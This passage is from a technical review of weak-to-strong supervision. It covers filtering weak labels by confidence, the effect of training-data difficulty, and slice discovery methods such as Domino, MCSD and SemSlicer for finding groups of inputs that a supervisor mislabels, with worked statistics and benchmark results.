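| Chess, Qwen3 14B | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |
| Chess, OLMo2 13B | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |

Of the eight students tested on multiple-choice questions, five did about as well with filtered labels as with gold ones (no statistically significant difference), one did better and two did worse. The gold-label students trained on at most 2,000 examples per question set, so they are a modest baseline. The possible overlap with MMLU may also affect these results. Filtering raised the 13-billion-parameter OLMo2 student's score by 6.2 points on average, but about 4.9 of these came from a gain of almost 25 points on OpenBookQA. The gains on SciQ and SocialIQA were 1.7 and 1.1 points.

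The number of examples also came from gold labels, since it was based on how many weak labels were right. For developers who lack this number, Uzunoğlu and colleagues suggest using a small gold sample to choose a score threshold. With 3,000 gold-labeled puzzles and a target error rate of 10%, they kept 16% of the chess labels, and the actual error rate stayed below the target. The statistical guarantee on the error rate holds only for a threshold fixed in advance. After correcting for the 3,000 thresholds they had tried, the lowest error rate they could guarantee was about 15%.

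### Filtering keeps mostly easy items

The labels most likely to be right are usually those on easy questions. Problems with a difficulty rating below 3 make up 25% of Omni-MATH but 83% of the problems kept for the 1.7-billion-parameter supervisor. Problems rated 4 or higher make up 67% of the pool but only 12% of the selection. The filter was also unreliable on the hard problems it kept, where only about 10 of the 51 labels were right.

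Training on easier items can in itself help a student. In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained students on random weak labels with the same mix of difficulty as the filtered ones. This raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 22.1% to 24.8%, close to the 25.4% from filtering. But it lowered a 14-billion-parameter student's accuracy from 38.1% to 35.9%, while filtering raised it to 44.1%, so easier puzzles can't explain the gains that larger students get from filtering.

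In 2023, Burns and colleagues tried filtering weak labels by the supervisor's own confidence, keeping only the most confident 5% to 20% of examples in each class. This helped when the weak labels were about 60% accurate, but not once accuracy reached 70% to 80%. A likely reason is that the threshold discards most of the data however good the labels are, while filtering improves label quality less when the labels are already good. In the newer multiple-choice tests, selecting examples by confidence changed the students' accuracy by only −0.3 to +0.4 points compared with random selection.

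Burns and colleagues also trained models on easy examples with gold labels, which isolates the effect of difficulty from that of label errors. Models trained on chess puzzles with low Lichess ratings improved on the average test puzzle, and often on puzzles rated up to 1,500 or higher. On puzzles rated above 2,000, they did no better than the same models without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. On language tasks, including harder examples in a training set of the same size generally raised accuracy, although large models trained only on easy examples often did well. Burns and colleagues concluded that generalizing from easy to hard examples is a real problem even without wrong labels.

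### Newer evidence on easy and hard training data

Later studies differ on how much models can learn from easy data. In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used the answers of thousands of language models to estimate the difficulty of questions in six datasets. They split each dataset into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Models did best on groups close in difficulty to their training group. As the gap grew, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model without fine-tuning. Training on neither easy nor hard groups gave consistent gains across the range. The groups were small, however, with about 76 examples each in the smallest dataset and 1,200 in the largest.

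Kordi and colleagues contrast this with a 2024 study by Hase and colleagues, in which training on easy data worked almost as well on hard problems as training on hard data. The training method may explain some of the disagreement. Kordi and colleagues used plain supervised fine-tuning. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training only on simpler planning tasks improved results on harder ones with every method except that one, and reinforcement learning did best. The AIME students in the trust-function experiments also learned by reinforcement learning, from mostly easy problems, and improved on a hard test. But Kordi and colleagues cite a study in which reinforcement learning worked best on the hardest examples.

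Training on problems of mixed difficulty seems the safest choice. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies on-policy distillation, in which a student writes its own answers and learns from a teacher's probabilities for them. Students trained only on grade-school problems or only on very hard ones generally did worse than students trained on a mix.

Strict filtering makes such a mix harder to keep. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* had a supervisor answer each mathematics question ten times and kept the questions on which its answers agreed most. Stricter thresholds made the labels more accurate, but beyond a certain point the student's performance fell. The share of counting and probability problems also fell, from 10.8% to 4.3%.

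Its remedy is to have the student trained on the filtered labels answer the discarded questions, then add its consistent answers to the training data. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model supervising a 70-billion one, accuracy on GSM8K was 75.2% without filtering, 80.3% with filtering and at best 81.5% after the second stage. Most of the gain came from the filter. By contrast, Burns and colleagues found that confidence thresholds helped only when the labels were very poor, both on language tasks and in chess. One reason may be that this filter uses agreement among ten worked answers, while theirs used the probability the supervisor gave to its label, but the models and tasks differed too.

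Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, keep every question. They use gold labels from another dataset to train the strong model to predict whether it can answer a question. If the model is at least 80% sure that it can, they train it on its own answer. Otherwise they train it on the weak label, adjusted slightly toward the labels of similar questions. With GPT-2 supervising a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy rose from 77.9% with ordinary training to 83.3% on SciQ, and from 72.0% to 75.1% on CosmosQA, a reading test. In a test with a stronger supervisor, the gain on CosmosQA vanished when the strong model did not use its own answers. The method still relies on the supervisor for questions the strong model doesn't know the answer to, where the strong model is least able to notice a mistake.

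### Errors that survive a perfect filter

A student can learn a supervisor's systematic error even after a filter removes every wrong label. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sarcastic messages are harmful and the supervisor labels all 1,000 safe. A perfect filter drops the 400 wrong labels and keeps the 600 right ones. Every sarcastic message left in the training set is then labeled "safe", so the student can learn to label all sarcastic messages safe. If that student relabels the discarded messages, it will probably label them safe again.

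Dropping all 1,000 messages would do less harm, because the student would rely on its general knowledge of threats instead. But the developer would first have to know that the errors occur in sarcastic messages, and a score for each label doesn't provide this information.

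## Algorithms that find groups of inputs a model gets wrong

Slice discovery methods find groups of inputs that a model gets wrong. They can help a developer learn that a weak supervisor fails on sarcastic messages, rather than only that certain labels look doubtful. Researchers developed most of these methods to debug image classifiers, but the methods take as input a set of items, gold labels and the model's answers, which a developer also has after auditing a weak supervisor.

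### The slice discovery problem

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, gave the problem a formal definition. A method receives a trained classifier and a set of labeled items, and returns functions that each sort items into or out of one group. The groups have to meet two requirements. They must be coherent, meaning that a person who knows the field would recognize what the members have in common, and the model must do worse on them:

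accuracy inside the group < accuracy outside it − ε

The developer chooses the margin ε. Each requirement is easy to meet alone. The supervisor has an accuracy of zero on the set of all its mistakes, but that set has no common theme. Messages about football share a clear theme, but the supervisor may do perfectly well on them.

For a weak supervisor, the procedure would be:

1. Set aside a random sample of inputs with gold labels, the audit sample, that the supervisor did not see in training.
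2. Have the supervisor label the sample, and mark which labels are wrong.
3. Run a slice discovery method on the inputs, gold labels and weak labels.
4. Find the members of each discovered group in the pool of weakly labeled data.
5. Check some of those members against new gold labels.

The supervisor's training data cannot serve as the audit sample. Deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, so their few mistakes there reveal little about how they fail on new inputs (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2025, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*).

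### Domino

Domino, the method that Eyuboglu and colleagues propose, has three stages: it embeds the items, groups them and describes the groups.

The embedding comes from a model such as CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions to turn both into lists of numbers. Matching images and captions get similar lists, so the distance between an image's list and a phrase's list measures how well the phrase describes the image. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained similar models for chest X-rays and brain recordings.

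The grouping stage fits a mixture model, which assumes that every item belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group has a typical region of the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. The model rates how well an item fits group *j* by

P(*j*) × P(embedding | *j*) × [P(true label | *j*) × P(prediction | *j*)]^γ

and divides by the total over all groups to get a probability of membership. The algorithm starts from a guess, computes every item's memberships, refits the groups to them, and repeats until little changes.

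The exponent γ sets how much the errors count compared with the content. Suppose two equally large groups of messages are both 95% harmful, and the supervisor calls 90% of group A safe but only 5% of group B. Suppose also that a harmful message with the weak label "safe" has an embedding four times as likely under B as under A. With γ = 0, only the content counts, and the message has a 20% chance of belonging to A. With γ = 1, the scores are 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 for A and 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.19 for B, so the chance rises to 82%. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions and can be far more than four times as likely under one group as under another, which is probably why the default γ is so high, at 10.

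Including both labels makes each group tend toward one kind of error, such as harmful messages that the supervisor calls safe. The hard items in the running example, where the supervisor mislabels 60% of each class, would therefore probably be split into at least two groups. A high γ can also make the algorithm collect the supervisor's mistakes and leave out similar items that it got right, which inflates the group's error rate.

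To describe a group, Domino averages the embeddings of its members and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class. It then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of candidate phrases and returns the closest phrase. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of misclassified bird photographs might be "bird". Text inputs don't need a joint embedding like this, because the descriptions are also text.

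Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known slices (groups of inputs a model gets wrong), and it identified the slice in 36% of them. In some of the slices, between 1% and 30% of the training labels were wrong. A student trained on a weak supervisor's labels also learns from wrong labels in some groups of inputs, so a developer could run Domino on the student to look for inherited errors.

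For classifiers trained on natural images, CLIP embeddings did no better than embeddings learned from images alone, but both beat the classifier's own internal representation by nearly 15 percentage points in the share of true slice members among the ten items that best fit a group. A supervisor that doesn't notice sarcasm may not separate sarcastic messages from literal ones internally, so an embedding from a stronger model is probably better than its own.

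### Grouping by cause, by neighbors and by named concepts

*Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* (Wang, Adebayo and colleagues, 2023) presents InfEmbed, a method that treats a group of errors as coherent if they are "wrong for the same reason". In the paper's example, a model that learned to detect hip fractures from one hospital's X-rays is moved to another hospital. It may fail on images that carry a trace of the first hospital's scanner, and also on kinds of patients the first hospital never treated. These errors have different causes, so they should be in different groups.

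The method measures cause by influence, an estimate of how much the loss on an audit item would change if the developer removed one training example and retrained the model. Two items belong together if the same training examples influence them in the same way. Comparing the influence of every training example would be slow, so the method compresses the influences on each item into a short list of numbers and applies K-means, a standard algorithm that groups nearby points.

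If one considers only the model's last layer, the similarity of two items reduces to

[(y − p) · (y′ − p′)] × [x · x′]

Here *x* is an item's internal representation, *y* is a list with 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere, *p* is the list of predicted probabilities, and the dots multiply two lists entry by entry and add the products. Suppose the supervisor gives two harmful messages probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 of being harmful. The first bracket is (0.9, −0.9) · (0.8, −0.8) = 1.44, which pulls them together if their representations are similar. For the first message and a safe message that the supervisor rates 90% likely to be harmful, the bracket is −1.62, which pushes the two apart. The method therefore separates kinds of error without a setting like γ.

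A variant of InfEmbed keeps splitting the data until it finds groups that meet a rule, such as having more than 20 items and accuracy below 50%. InfEmbed needs the supervisor's weights and training data, so it can't be used with human supervisors or with models that a developer can use only through an outside service. Domino needs only the supervisor's answers.

Yu and colleagues build coherence into the search directly. Their method, MCSD, links every item to its nearest neighbors in an embedding space, then chooses a set of a fixed size that maximizes

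total loss of the chosen items + λ × number of neighbor links among them

The method scores a group by adding up its members' losses, plus λ for each link a member has to another member. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right one has a loss of 0, twenty mistakes with no links between them score 20. Twenty sarcastic messages, 12 of them wrongly labeled and each linked to six others in the group, score 12 + 120λ. With λ = 0.1 that is 24, so the method picks the sarcastic messages. With λ = 0, it would return mistakes whether or not they were related. It finds one group at a time, and the developer can remove that group and run it again. Because it measures errors only by the loss, it also works on tasks whose answers are not classes. In one test on a model that locates pedestrians and traffic lights, the images it found were all nighttime scenes.

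MCSD also worked on text. A classifier built on BERT, an older language model, recognized 61% of the toxic comments in a public dataset, but only 25% of those in the group that MCSD found. Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT compare ten comments from this group with ten toxic comments in general, then checked its answer. They found that the group mostly expressed positive attitudes toward minorities, which the classifier apparently treated as a sign that a comment was harmless. However, ten comments are a small sample for describing a whole group.

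All of these methods form groups first and describe them afterwards. *HiBug2* (2025) discusses methods that do the opposite: a model tags every image with attributes, and the method then looks for combinations of attributes with many errors. These groups are easy to understand, but the number of combinations grows fast. With 20 yes-or-no tags, there are already 760 combinations of values for two tags.

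Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, use names from the start and tie them to how the model decides. Their method applies to concept bottleneck models, which first predict named concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then predict the class from those concepts alone. It has three steps:

1. Find the concepts that most affect the wrong answers, by switching each one on and off and measuring how far the predicted classes move.
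2. Group the misclassified items by the model's scores for these concepts.
3. Name each group after the concepts whose change would do most to move its members out of the group.

In a set of bird photographs, the method found landbirds that the model took for waterbirds because it wrongly predicted "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data are waterbirds. In other groups, such as men with blond hair, the model predicted the concepts correctly, but the combination was rare. This suggests collecting more examples instead of better concept labels.

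The method groups the errors of a concept bottleneck model, and a weak supervisor is rarely one. A developer could train such a model alongside the supervisor, but the groups would describe that model's errors, not the supervisor's. Because the method groups only misclassified items, calculating an error rate for a group of 12 errors also requires counting the similar items that the supervisor got right.

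### Methods built for text

Domino's grouping uses an item's true label, which the developer doesn't have for the pool. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2022) handles this with Edisa, a version of Domino for text. Edisa fits the groups on gold-labeled items, using the gap between the true label and the predicted probabilities in place of the label. For an unlabeled item, it adds up how well the item fits a group under each label it could have.

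Edisa was tested on nine classification datasets with three language models. Among the unlabeled items it flagged, BERT was wrong on 63%, RoBERTa on 57% and ELECTRA on 51%. Picking the same number of items by low confidence gave error rates of 51%, 50% and 47%. The gain was smallest for ELECTRA, the most accurate model, which made few mistakes for Edisa to learn from.

Hua and colleagues recommend a gold-labeled set at least twice as large as the data being searched. No developer using weak labels would have that many gold labels, since the point of weak labels is to have far more of them than gold ones. But their test sets were small, and the number of errors in the gold sample may matter more than its size relative to the searched data.

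*DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) produces a written description of each group, which anyone can apply to a new text without knowing its true label. The method clusters gold-labeled texts by embedding and keeps the clusters with above-average error rates. One language model describes what the texts in a cluster have in common, and a second checks which texts, inside and outside the cluster, fit the description. The first model then revises the description, up to five times, until it fits more than 80% of the cluster and less than 20% of the other texts.

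The 20% limit is too loose for a rare slice. If 20 of 1,000 texts belong to the slice, a description that barely passes could fit 16 of them and just under 196 of the others, so more than 90% of the texts it selects would be outside the slice. A developer would need to set a much lower limit.

Other methods for text differ in the kind of description they produce. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) presents PREMISE, which searches for a short list of word combinations, without repetition, that separate a classifier's right answers from its wrong ones. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) reports mixed results from simply giving GPT-4o the items that another model got wrong and asking for shared properties.

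A person can also help define the group. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) train a small classifier to recognize members of a group and ask an annotator to label only the items the classifier is least certain about. For one group of online comments, the classifier reached 85.8% accuracy after 250 annotations out of a possible 12,504. High accuracy is easy to reach for a rare group, since always answering "no" is 98% accurate if the group covers 2% of items.

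### Language models that grade answers

When the weak supervisor compares two answers to a prompt, the feature that misleads it may be a difference between the answers instead of a property of either one. To look for such differences, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, subtract the embedding of one answer from that of the other and train a sparse autoencoder on the results. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents each input with only a few active features out of a larger set. GPT-5.1 describes each feature from the five pairs that activate it most, and GPT-5 mini tests the description on 100 other pairs.

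Of 32 features, 18 got a description that passed the test, compared with 4 for a standard method without the limit on active features. Wedgwood and colleagues then estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning with human raters and with three language models, holding answer length and the other features fixed. Fulfilling an inappropriate request instead of refusing it helped an answer about six percentage points less with GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 than with human raters.

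A developer can look for wrong weak labels among pairs with such a feature, but a difference from human raters isn't necessarily an error, because people on the internet may reward an answer that a careful expert would reject. Gold labels for those pairs would show whether the weak labels are wrong.

*RewardExplainer* (2026) applies a similar idea to reward models. It derived six habits that one model may reward without good reason, including needless elaboration and prestigious-sounding language, from 50 pairs of answers scored by that model. Fine-tuning three reward models on data built from these habits improved their results on two tests of such biases.

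### An audit with 1,000 gold labels

Suppose a developer audits the supervisor from the running example, which is wrong 16% of the time, by comparing its labels with gold labels on 1,000 random inputs. If sarcastic messages make up 2% of all inputs, the sample contains about 20 of them. If the supervisor mislabels 12 of 20, its estimated error rate on sarcastic messages is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 39% to 78%.

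Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for judging whether such a group is worth acting on. A group's coverage is its share of all errors, here 12 / 160 = 7.5%. Its error ratio is its wrong answers divided by its right ones, here 12 / 8 = 1.5. They treat groups with a ratio of 0.5 or more as worth teaching to users.

If the developer had decided to examine sarcasm before seeing any results, the evidence would be strong, because 20 random items would contain 12 or more errors only about once in 100,000 samples. But an algorithm that searches for the worst group selects it partly because chance gave it extra errors. Suppose the supervisor's errors fell completely at random and someone split the audit sample into 50 arbitrary groups of 20. There would be about a 79% chance that at least one group had seven or more errors (an error rate of 35% or higher). Slice discovery methods search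 far more than 50 possible groups, and MCSD returns a group of the chosen size whether or not a real slice exists.

The interval of 39% to 78% doesn't account for the search, so the developer needs gold labels that the search didn't use. Splitting the audit sample would leave too few, because half of it would contain about 10 sarcastic messages, and 6 errors among those would give an interval of 31% to 83%.

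It is better to look for new members of the slice in the pool. Membership has to depend on the input alone, for example on a written description, because a rule that also uses the true label and the prediction can select errors on the new data too. If the pool has 50,000 messages, about 1,000 should be sarcastic, and the developer can get gold labels for 100 of them. Finding 100 by random sampling would take about 5,000 gold labels. If 45 of the 100 have wrong labels, the confidence interval for the error rate is 36% to 55%, so the slice is real but the first estimate was too high.

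A slice covering 0.2% of inputs would have about two items in the audit sample, too few for any of these methods to find. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like theirs can give a false sense of security about failures it misses.

### Relabeling, dropping or correcting a slice

Once a slice has passed the check, the most reliable way to act on it is to replace its weak labels with gold ones, which takes another 900 labels in this example. Reversing the weak labels requires no new labels but helps only if more than half are wrong. If 60% were wrong, reversing them would leave 40% wrong. The check found 45% wrong, so reversing them would raise the share of wrong labels to 55%.

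Hua and colleagues tested reversal by changing a model's answers on the items that Edisa flagged. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points on average for BERT and 2.9 for RoBERTa, and fell by 0.2 for ELECTRA. For BERT and RoBERTa, the gains were about 10 to 13 points on comments about gender and race, and 2 points or less on the other seven datasets.

Dropping the slice removes 450 wrong labels and 550 right ones. This only lowers the share of wrong labels in the pool from 16% to 15.4%, but the student no longer learns a false rule about sarcasm.

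The developer could also keep the weak labels and give the slice its own transition matrix. Forward correction would use the slice's matrix for sarcastic messages and the general one for everything else. The class-level assumption would then have to hold only within each group. Suppose 60 of the 100 checked messages are harmful and 40 are safe, and the supervisor flags 25% of the harmful ones and none of the safe ones, which accounts for the 45 wrong labels. The matrices are:

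| True class | General matrix: flagged | Slice matrix: flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 70% | 25% |
| Safe | 10% | 0% |

With the general matrix, a message counts as harmful only if its noisy probability is above 0.4, so harmful sarcastic messages, at 0.25, count as safe. The slice's own matrix lowers the cut-off to 0.125, so they are correctly classified as harmful. The estimate of 25% has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, but the classification stays correct for any estimate below 50%.

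The result is much less reliable if the 100 messages are half harmful and half safe, and the supervisor flags 20% of the harmful ones and 10% of the safe ones, which also gives 45 errors. The two rates differ by only 10 percentage points, and the standard error of that difference is 7 points with 50 gold labels per class. Reducing it to 2 points would take about 1,250 gold labels. The pool has only 1,000 sarcastic messages, so relabeling the whole slice would take fewer labels. A slice-level matrix is therefore most useful for a large slice on which the supervisor errs mainly in one direction.

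The matrix also doesn't help if the supervisor flags no sarcastic messages, or if the student can predict which ones the supervisor will flag. Smaller slices would make the assumption more accurate, but each slice needs its own gold labels.

*Shoring Up the Foundations* (2022) uses a related idea to combine several sources of weak labels. It divides an embedding space into parts and estimates each source's accuracy separately in each part. This works if the true labels don't vary much within a part, so the parts must not be too large. The parts cover the whole space, whereas a developer who corrects only discovered slices can use the gold labels where the supervisor fails most.

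## How well discovered error groups hold up

Developers who use slice discovery need to know how far to trust the groups it returns. Some researchers test this by planting a slice in the data and checking whether an algorithm finds it. Others show the discovered groups to people and check what those people conclude.

### Benchmarks with planted slices

Eyuboglu and colleagues built their benchmark from datasets with extra annotations, such as subclasses or facial attributes. They altered the training data by making a subclass rare, correlating the class with an unrelated attribute, or giving one subclass wrong labels. Then they trained a classifier and kept the case only if the classifier's accuracy was at least 10 points lower on the slice. This produced 984 cases with photographs, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with brain recordings.

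Domino found the planted slice in 36% of these cases, while earlier methods found it in no more than 23%. Domino's figure probably understates how often it finds a real weakness, because a trained classifier usually has other weaknesses that nobody planted, and finding those doesn't count toward the score. Scores were often higher in a second set of tests, which replaced the classifier with simulated predictions whose errors outside the slice were random.

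Slices were particularly hard to find when the planted flaw was mild. When the flaw was a correlated attribute, Domino did worse on photographs than sorting items by true class and predicted class. Domino also had trouble naming slices. It ranked the slice's exact name or a synonym first among thousands of candidate phrases in 35% to 41% of the photograph cases, depending on the kind of flaw.

Yu and colleagues compared their 2025 method, MCSD, with Domino on 886 cases from the same benchmark. The table shows precision at 10, the share of the ten items most typical of a discovered group that belong to the planted slice.

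| Planted flaw | Domino | MCSD |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated attribute | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Rare subclass | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Wrong labels in one subclass | 51.7% | 60.6% |

The setting in the last row is the closest to training a student on a weak supervisor's labels. There, about four of the ten items MCSD ranks as most typical of the slice lie outside it. Its average precision, which also counts lower-ranked items, is only 38.4%.

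### What the scores reward

Precision at 10 is based only on a group's ten most typical members. Suppose the planted slice is 100 sarcastic messages. One algorithm splits them into four groups of 25. Another returns a single group of 400 that contains all 100, with sarcastic messages as its ten most typical members. Both get a perfect precision at 10.

Homogeneity, the share of a group that belongs to the planted slice, is 100% for each small group and 25% for the large one. Completeness is highest when one group holds the whole slice, so the large group scores better on it. A developer who wants to correct weak labels needs groups that score well on both measures, because dropping one of the small groups leaves 75 sarcastic messages in the training data, and dropping the large group throws away 300 unrelated ones.

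Completeness and similar measures are hard to apply because a discovered group may cover half of one planted slice or parts of two. *GH-ESD* (2025), a method for finding slices in tasks such as object detection, notes that recall therefore depends on how groups are matched to slices, which is why earlier work mostly reports precision.

Precision also depends on the matching rule, because benchmarks compare each planted slice with whichever group fits it best. A score of 0.3 can therefore arise by chance. If the slice makes up 10% of the data and an algorithm returns 20 random groups, there is a 77% chance that at least one group has three or more slice members among its top ten.

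Konforti and colleagues report homogeneity as well as precision for their 2026 method, CB-SLICE, on four image datasets with two known slices each. These are the results for one of the types of model they tested:

| Dataset | Domino: precision at 10 | Domino: homogeneity | CB-SLICE: precision at 10 | CB-SLICE: homogeneity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on unusual backgrounds | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
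| Faces | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Sums of two digits | 0.41 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

On the bird photographs, most of Domino's ten most typical items belonged to the planted slice, but three quarters of the whole group did not. Konforti and colleagues prefer homogeneity to completeness because a broad slice can contain several separate problems. They acknowledge that this preference may favor many small groups.

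They attribute CB-SLICE's lead partly to the fact that it groups only misclassified items. A pure group of errors can still come from a kind of input that the model usually gets right. In their bird data, for example, the model correctly classified about 80% of all landbirds photographed over water, although this was one of the planted slices.

### Whether people draw the right conclusion

Someone looking at a group of errors has to work out what the errors have in common, and then whether the model fails on everything of that kind. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested this with 15 computer science students who had some training in machine learning. The model detected objects in everyday photographs, and the study covered airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli.

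Each student saw 12 groups of 20 images, with the model's errors marked. The groups came from Domino, from PlaneSpot (a similar method that uses the model's own internal representation) or from a baseline that picked misclassified images at random. For each group, the student described where the model seemed to fail and marked the images that fit the description. Three students saw each group, without knowing which method had produced it.

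To check a description, Johnson and colleagues searched for up to 40 new images that matched it. They counted the description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was more than 20 points below its accuracy on typical images of the same object. They found enough matching images for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

| Source of the group | Correct descriptions | Images that fit the description, out of 20 |
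|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only the difference between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant. Domino's lead over PlaneSpot could be due to chance, and the students found the two methods' groups equally coherent.

Groups that looked coherent were no more likely to have correct descriptions. When at least 15 of a group's 20 images fit its description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions from the two algorithms. In the other 40% of these groups, the model did not underperform by 20 points or more on the described kind of image. Johnson and colleagues suggest that because the algorithms search for errors, they pick out the failures from a kind of image that the model usually handles well.

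The students also disagreed with one another. All three gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for 25% of the algorithms' groups, and each gave a different one for 30%. Specialists who know their data well might do better.

The results of these checks depended on how the researchers searched for matching images. They used CLIP, the image-and-text model that Domino also uses, to rank images by similarity to the description. The object detector found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 images that CLIP rated closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli images. In a small test with five descriptions, its accuracy on matching images was 47% with one search method and 30% with another. The ranking of the three conditions stayed the same under every method they tried, but an error rate measured on the most similar items can be far from the rate for the whole group.

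### Checking a description against every input

Semantic slicing avoids the similarity search by having a language model decide whether each input in the dataset fits a description. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, built SemSlicer to do this. SemSlicer phrases the description as a question, such as "Is the text related to Muslims?" GPT-4 can refine the question and answers it for eight inputs. A smaller, cheaper model then answers it for the whole dataset, using those eight answers as examples.

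Yang and colleagues tested the tool on 26 slices with known members in four text datasets. Its F1 score, which combines the share of selected texts that belong to the slice with the share of the slice's texts that were selected, averaged 72% without human help and 76% when a person edited the questions. The tool did worse on rare slices, averaging 57% without human help on online comments that mention particular groups of people, where every slice covered less than 3% of the data. Some of the apparent mistakes may be annotators' errors. The researchers reread 40 texts that the tool seemed to have selected wrongly and judged that 24 did belong.

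The selections were still good enough to show where a classifier was weak. Seven of the 26 slices had significantly lower accuracy than their dataset as a whole. The tool found all seven and wrongly flagged one other. Labeling 6,000 comments for one slice cost about $1.70 with the tool, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers.

Keyword searches did much worse. Searching hotel reviews for "location" found about 6% of the reviews on that subject. A longer list of patterns, which the researchers wrote after reading 30% of the slice, found 65%.

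When a developer with weak labels selects an error group imperfectly, the group can look much less serious than it is. Suppose the supervisor mislabels 60% of sarcastic messages and 15% of others. If half the messages selected as sarcastic are not, the measured error rate would be 37.5% instead of 60%. The model that selects the messages must also recognize sarcasm better than the supervisor does.

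The developer may also have to revise the description. A researcher who tried the tool asked for texts about gender and got many that merely contained gendered pronouns. The researcher wanted texts about power imbalance, and a second search for those gave useful results.

### Weak labels corrected by slice

All the tests so far had true labels to search with. Shin, Cromp and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Source Bias for Fairer Weak Supervision*, ran Domino on weak labels and then measured how well the student did:

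1. Several cheap sources, such as hand-written rules, label each item, and a model combines their answers into one weak label and a probability.
2. Domino searches for groups, using the weak label in place of the true label and the probability in place of a classifier's output. The researchers use two of the groups it finds.
3. For each source, they estimate its accuracy in each group from the sources' labels alone.
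4. Where a source is clearly less accurate in one group, each item in that group takes the source's label for the most similar item in the other group. Two of the three versions first shift the items of the weaker group so that the two groups overlap.
5. They combine the corrected labels and train a logistic regression on them.

The table gives the student's F1 score on two of the five datasets:

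| Training labels | Census | Mushroom |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.634 | 0.982 |
| Weak labels, uncorrected | 0.551 | 0.866 |
| Corrected, no shift | 0.568 | 0.790 |
| Corrected, linear shift | 0.547 | 0.903 |
| Corrected, flexible shift | 0.552 | 0.935 |

The best version on each dataset closed more than half of the gap to true labels on Mushroom and a fifth of it on Census. But the version that did best on Census made the student worse on Mushroom, and a developer without true labels could not have known which one to choose. On the Tennis dataset, the versions scored between 0.575 and 0.819. On Basketball, none scored above 0.261, compared with 0.855 for true labels.

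The gains also don't show that Domino found the sources' mistakes. Because it used the weak label in place of the true one, it could detect only where the combined label was uncertain, not where it was wrong. If every source missed sarcastic threats, the combined label would be confidently wrong and Domino would not detect the errors. Shin and colleagues did not compare Domino's groups with random ones, so some of the gain may come from the relabeling step alone.

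Their method needs several sources to compare, but a weak supervisor is a single model. Their student was also much simpler than a language model. Nobody seems to have run a similar test yet in which one language model supervises a stronger one.

Older work used slices that people defined by hand. *Slice-based Learning* (2019) marked slices with the rules that had produced the weak labels, so that the student could treat those inputs differently. On two tasks of finding relationships in text, F1 rose by 0.9 and 1.3 points overall, and by up to 15.9 points on the slices. With *Overton* (2019), a system for maintaining machine-learning products, engineers tag slices and then correct or add labels within them. One product gained more than 50 points of F1 on a slice of rare, complex cases. The training data was the same, so the gain probably came from the extra capacity the system gives each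 slice, not from better labels.

### Limits of the search

A search can find only groups whose examples lie close together in the embedding. Embeddings from other models usually group errors better than the classifier's own representation, but Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the advantage was much smaller when the classifier relied on a correlated attribute. A model that uses an attribute has to represent it, so if a supervisor judges answers by their length, its own representation will probably show this. Eyuboglu and colleagues also warn that embeddings trained on web data may reflect social biases, and ask whether this makes failures on underrepresented groups harder to find.

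The published results also rely on far more gold labels than a developer with weak labels would have. Johnson and colleagues trained their model on 15% of the photographs and kept 75%, all with true labels, for the search. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that rare slices were generally the hardest to find, even with large datasets. But Yu and colleagues got better results with Domino on rare slices than on correlated ones, so which kind is harder may depend on the images.

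Researchers make planted slices from annotations, so every planted slice has a name. Benchmarks built on these slices therefore can't show what share of a model's ordinary errors fall into groups that a person could describe. A supervisor's errors on hard mathematics problems, for instance, may have nothing in common except that the problems are hard. Konforti and colleagues note that some discovered groups are just noise, and they rank groups by how consistent their errors are and how similar their members are.

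Even if no describable group exists, the student may copy the errors, because it can use features nobody has described. The test on held-out weak labels that Chen and colleagues ran on Clothing1M can check for this without anyone having to define a group.
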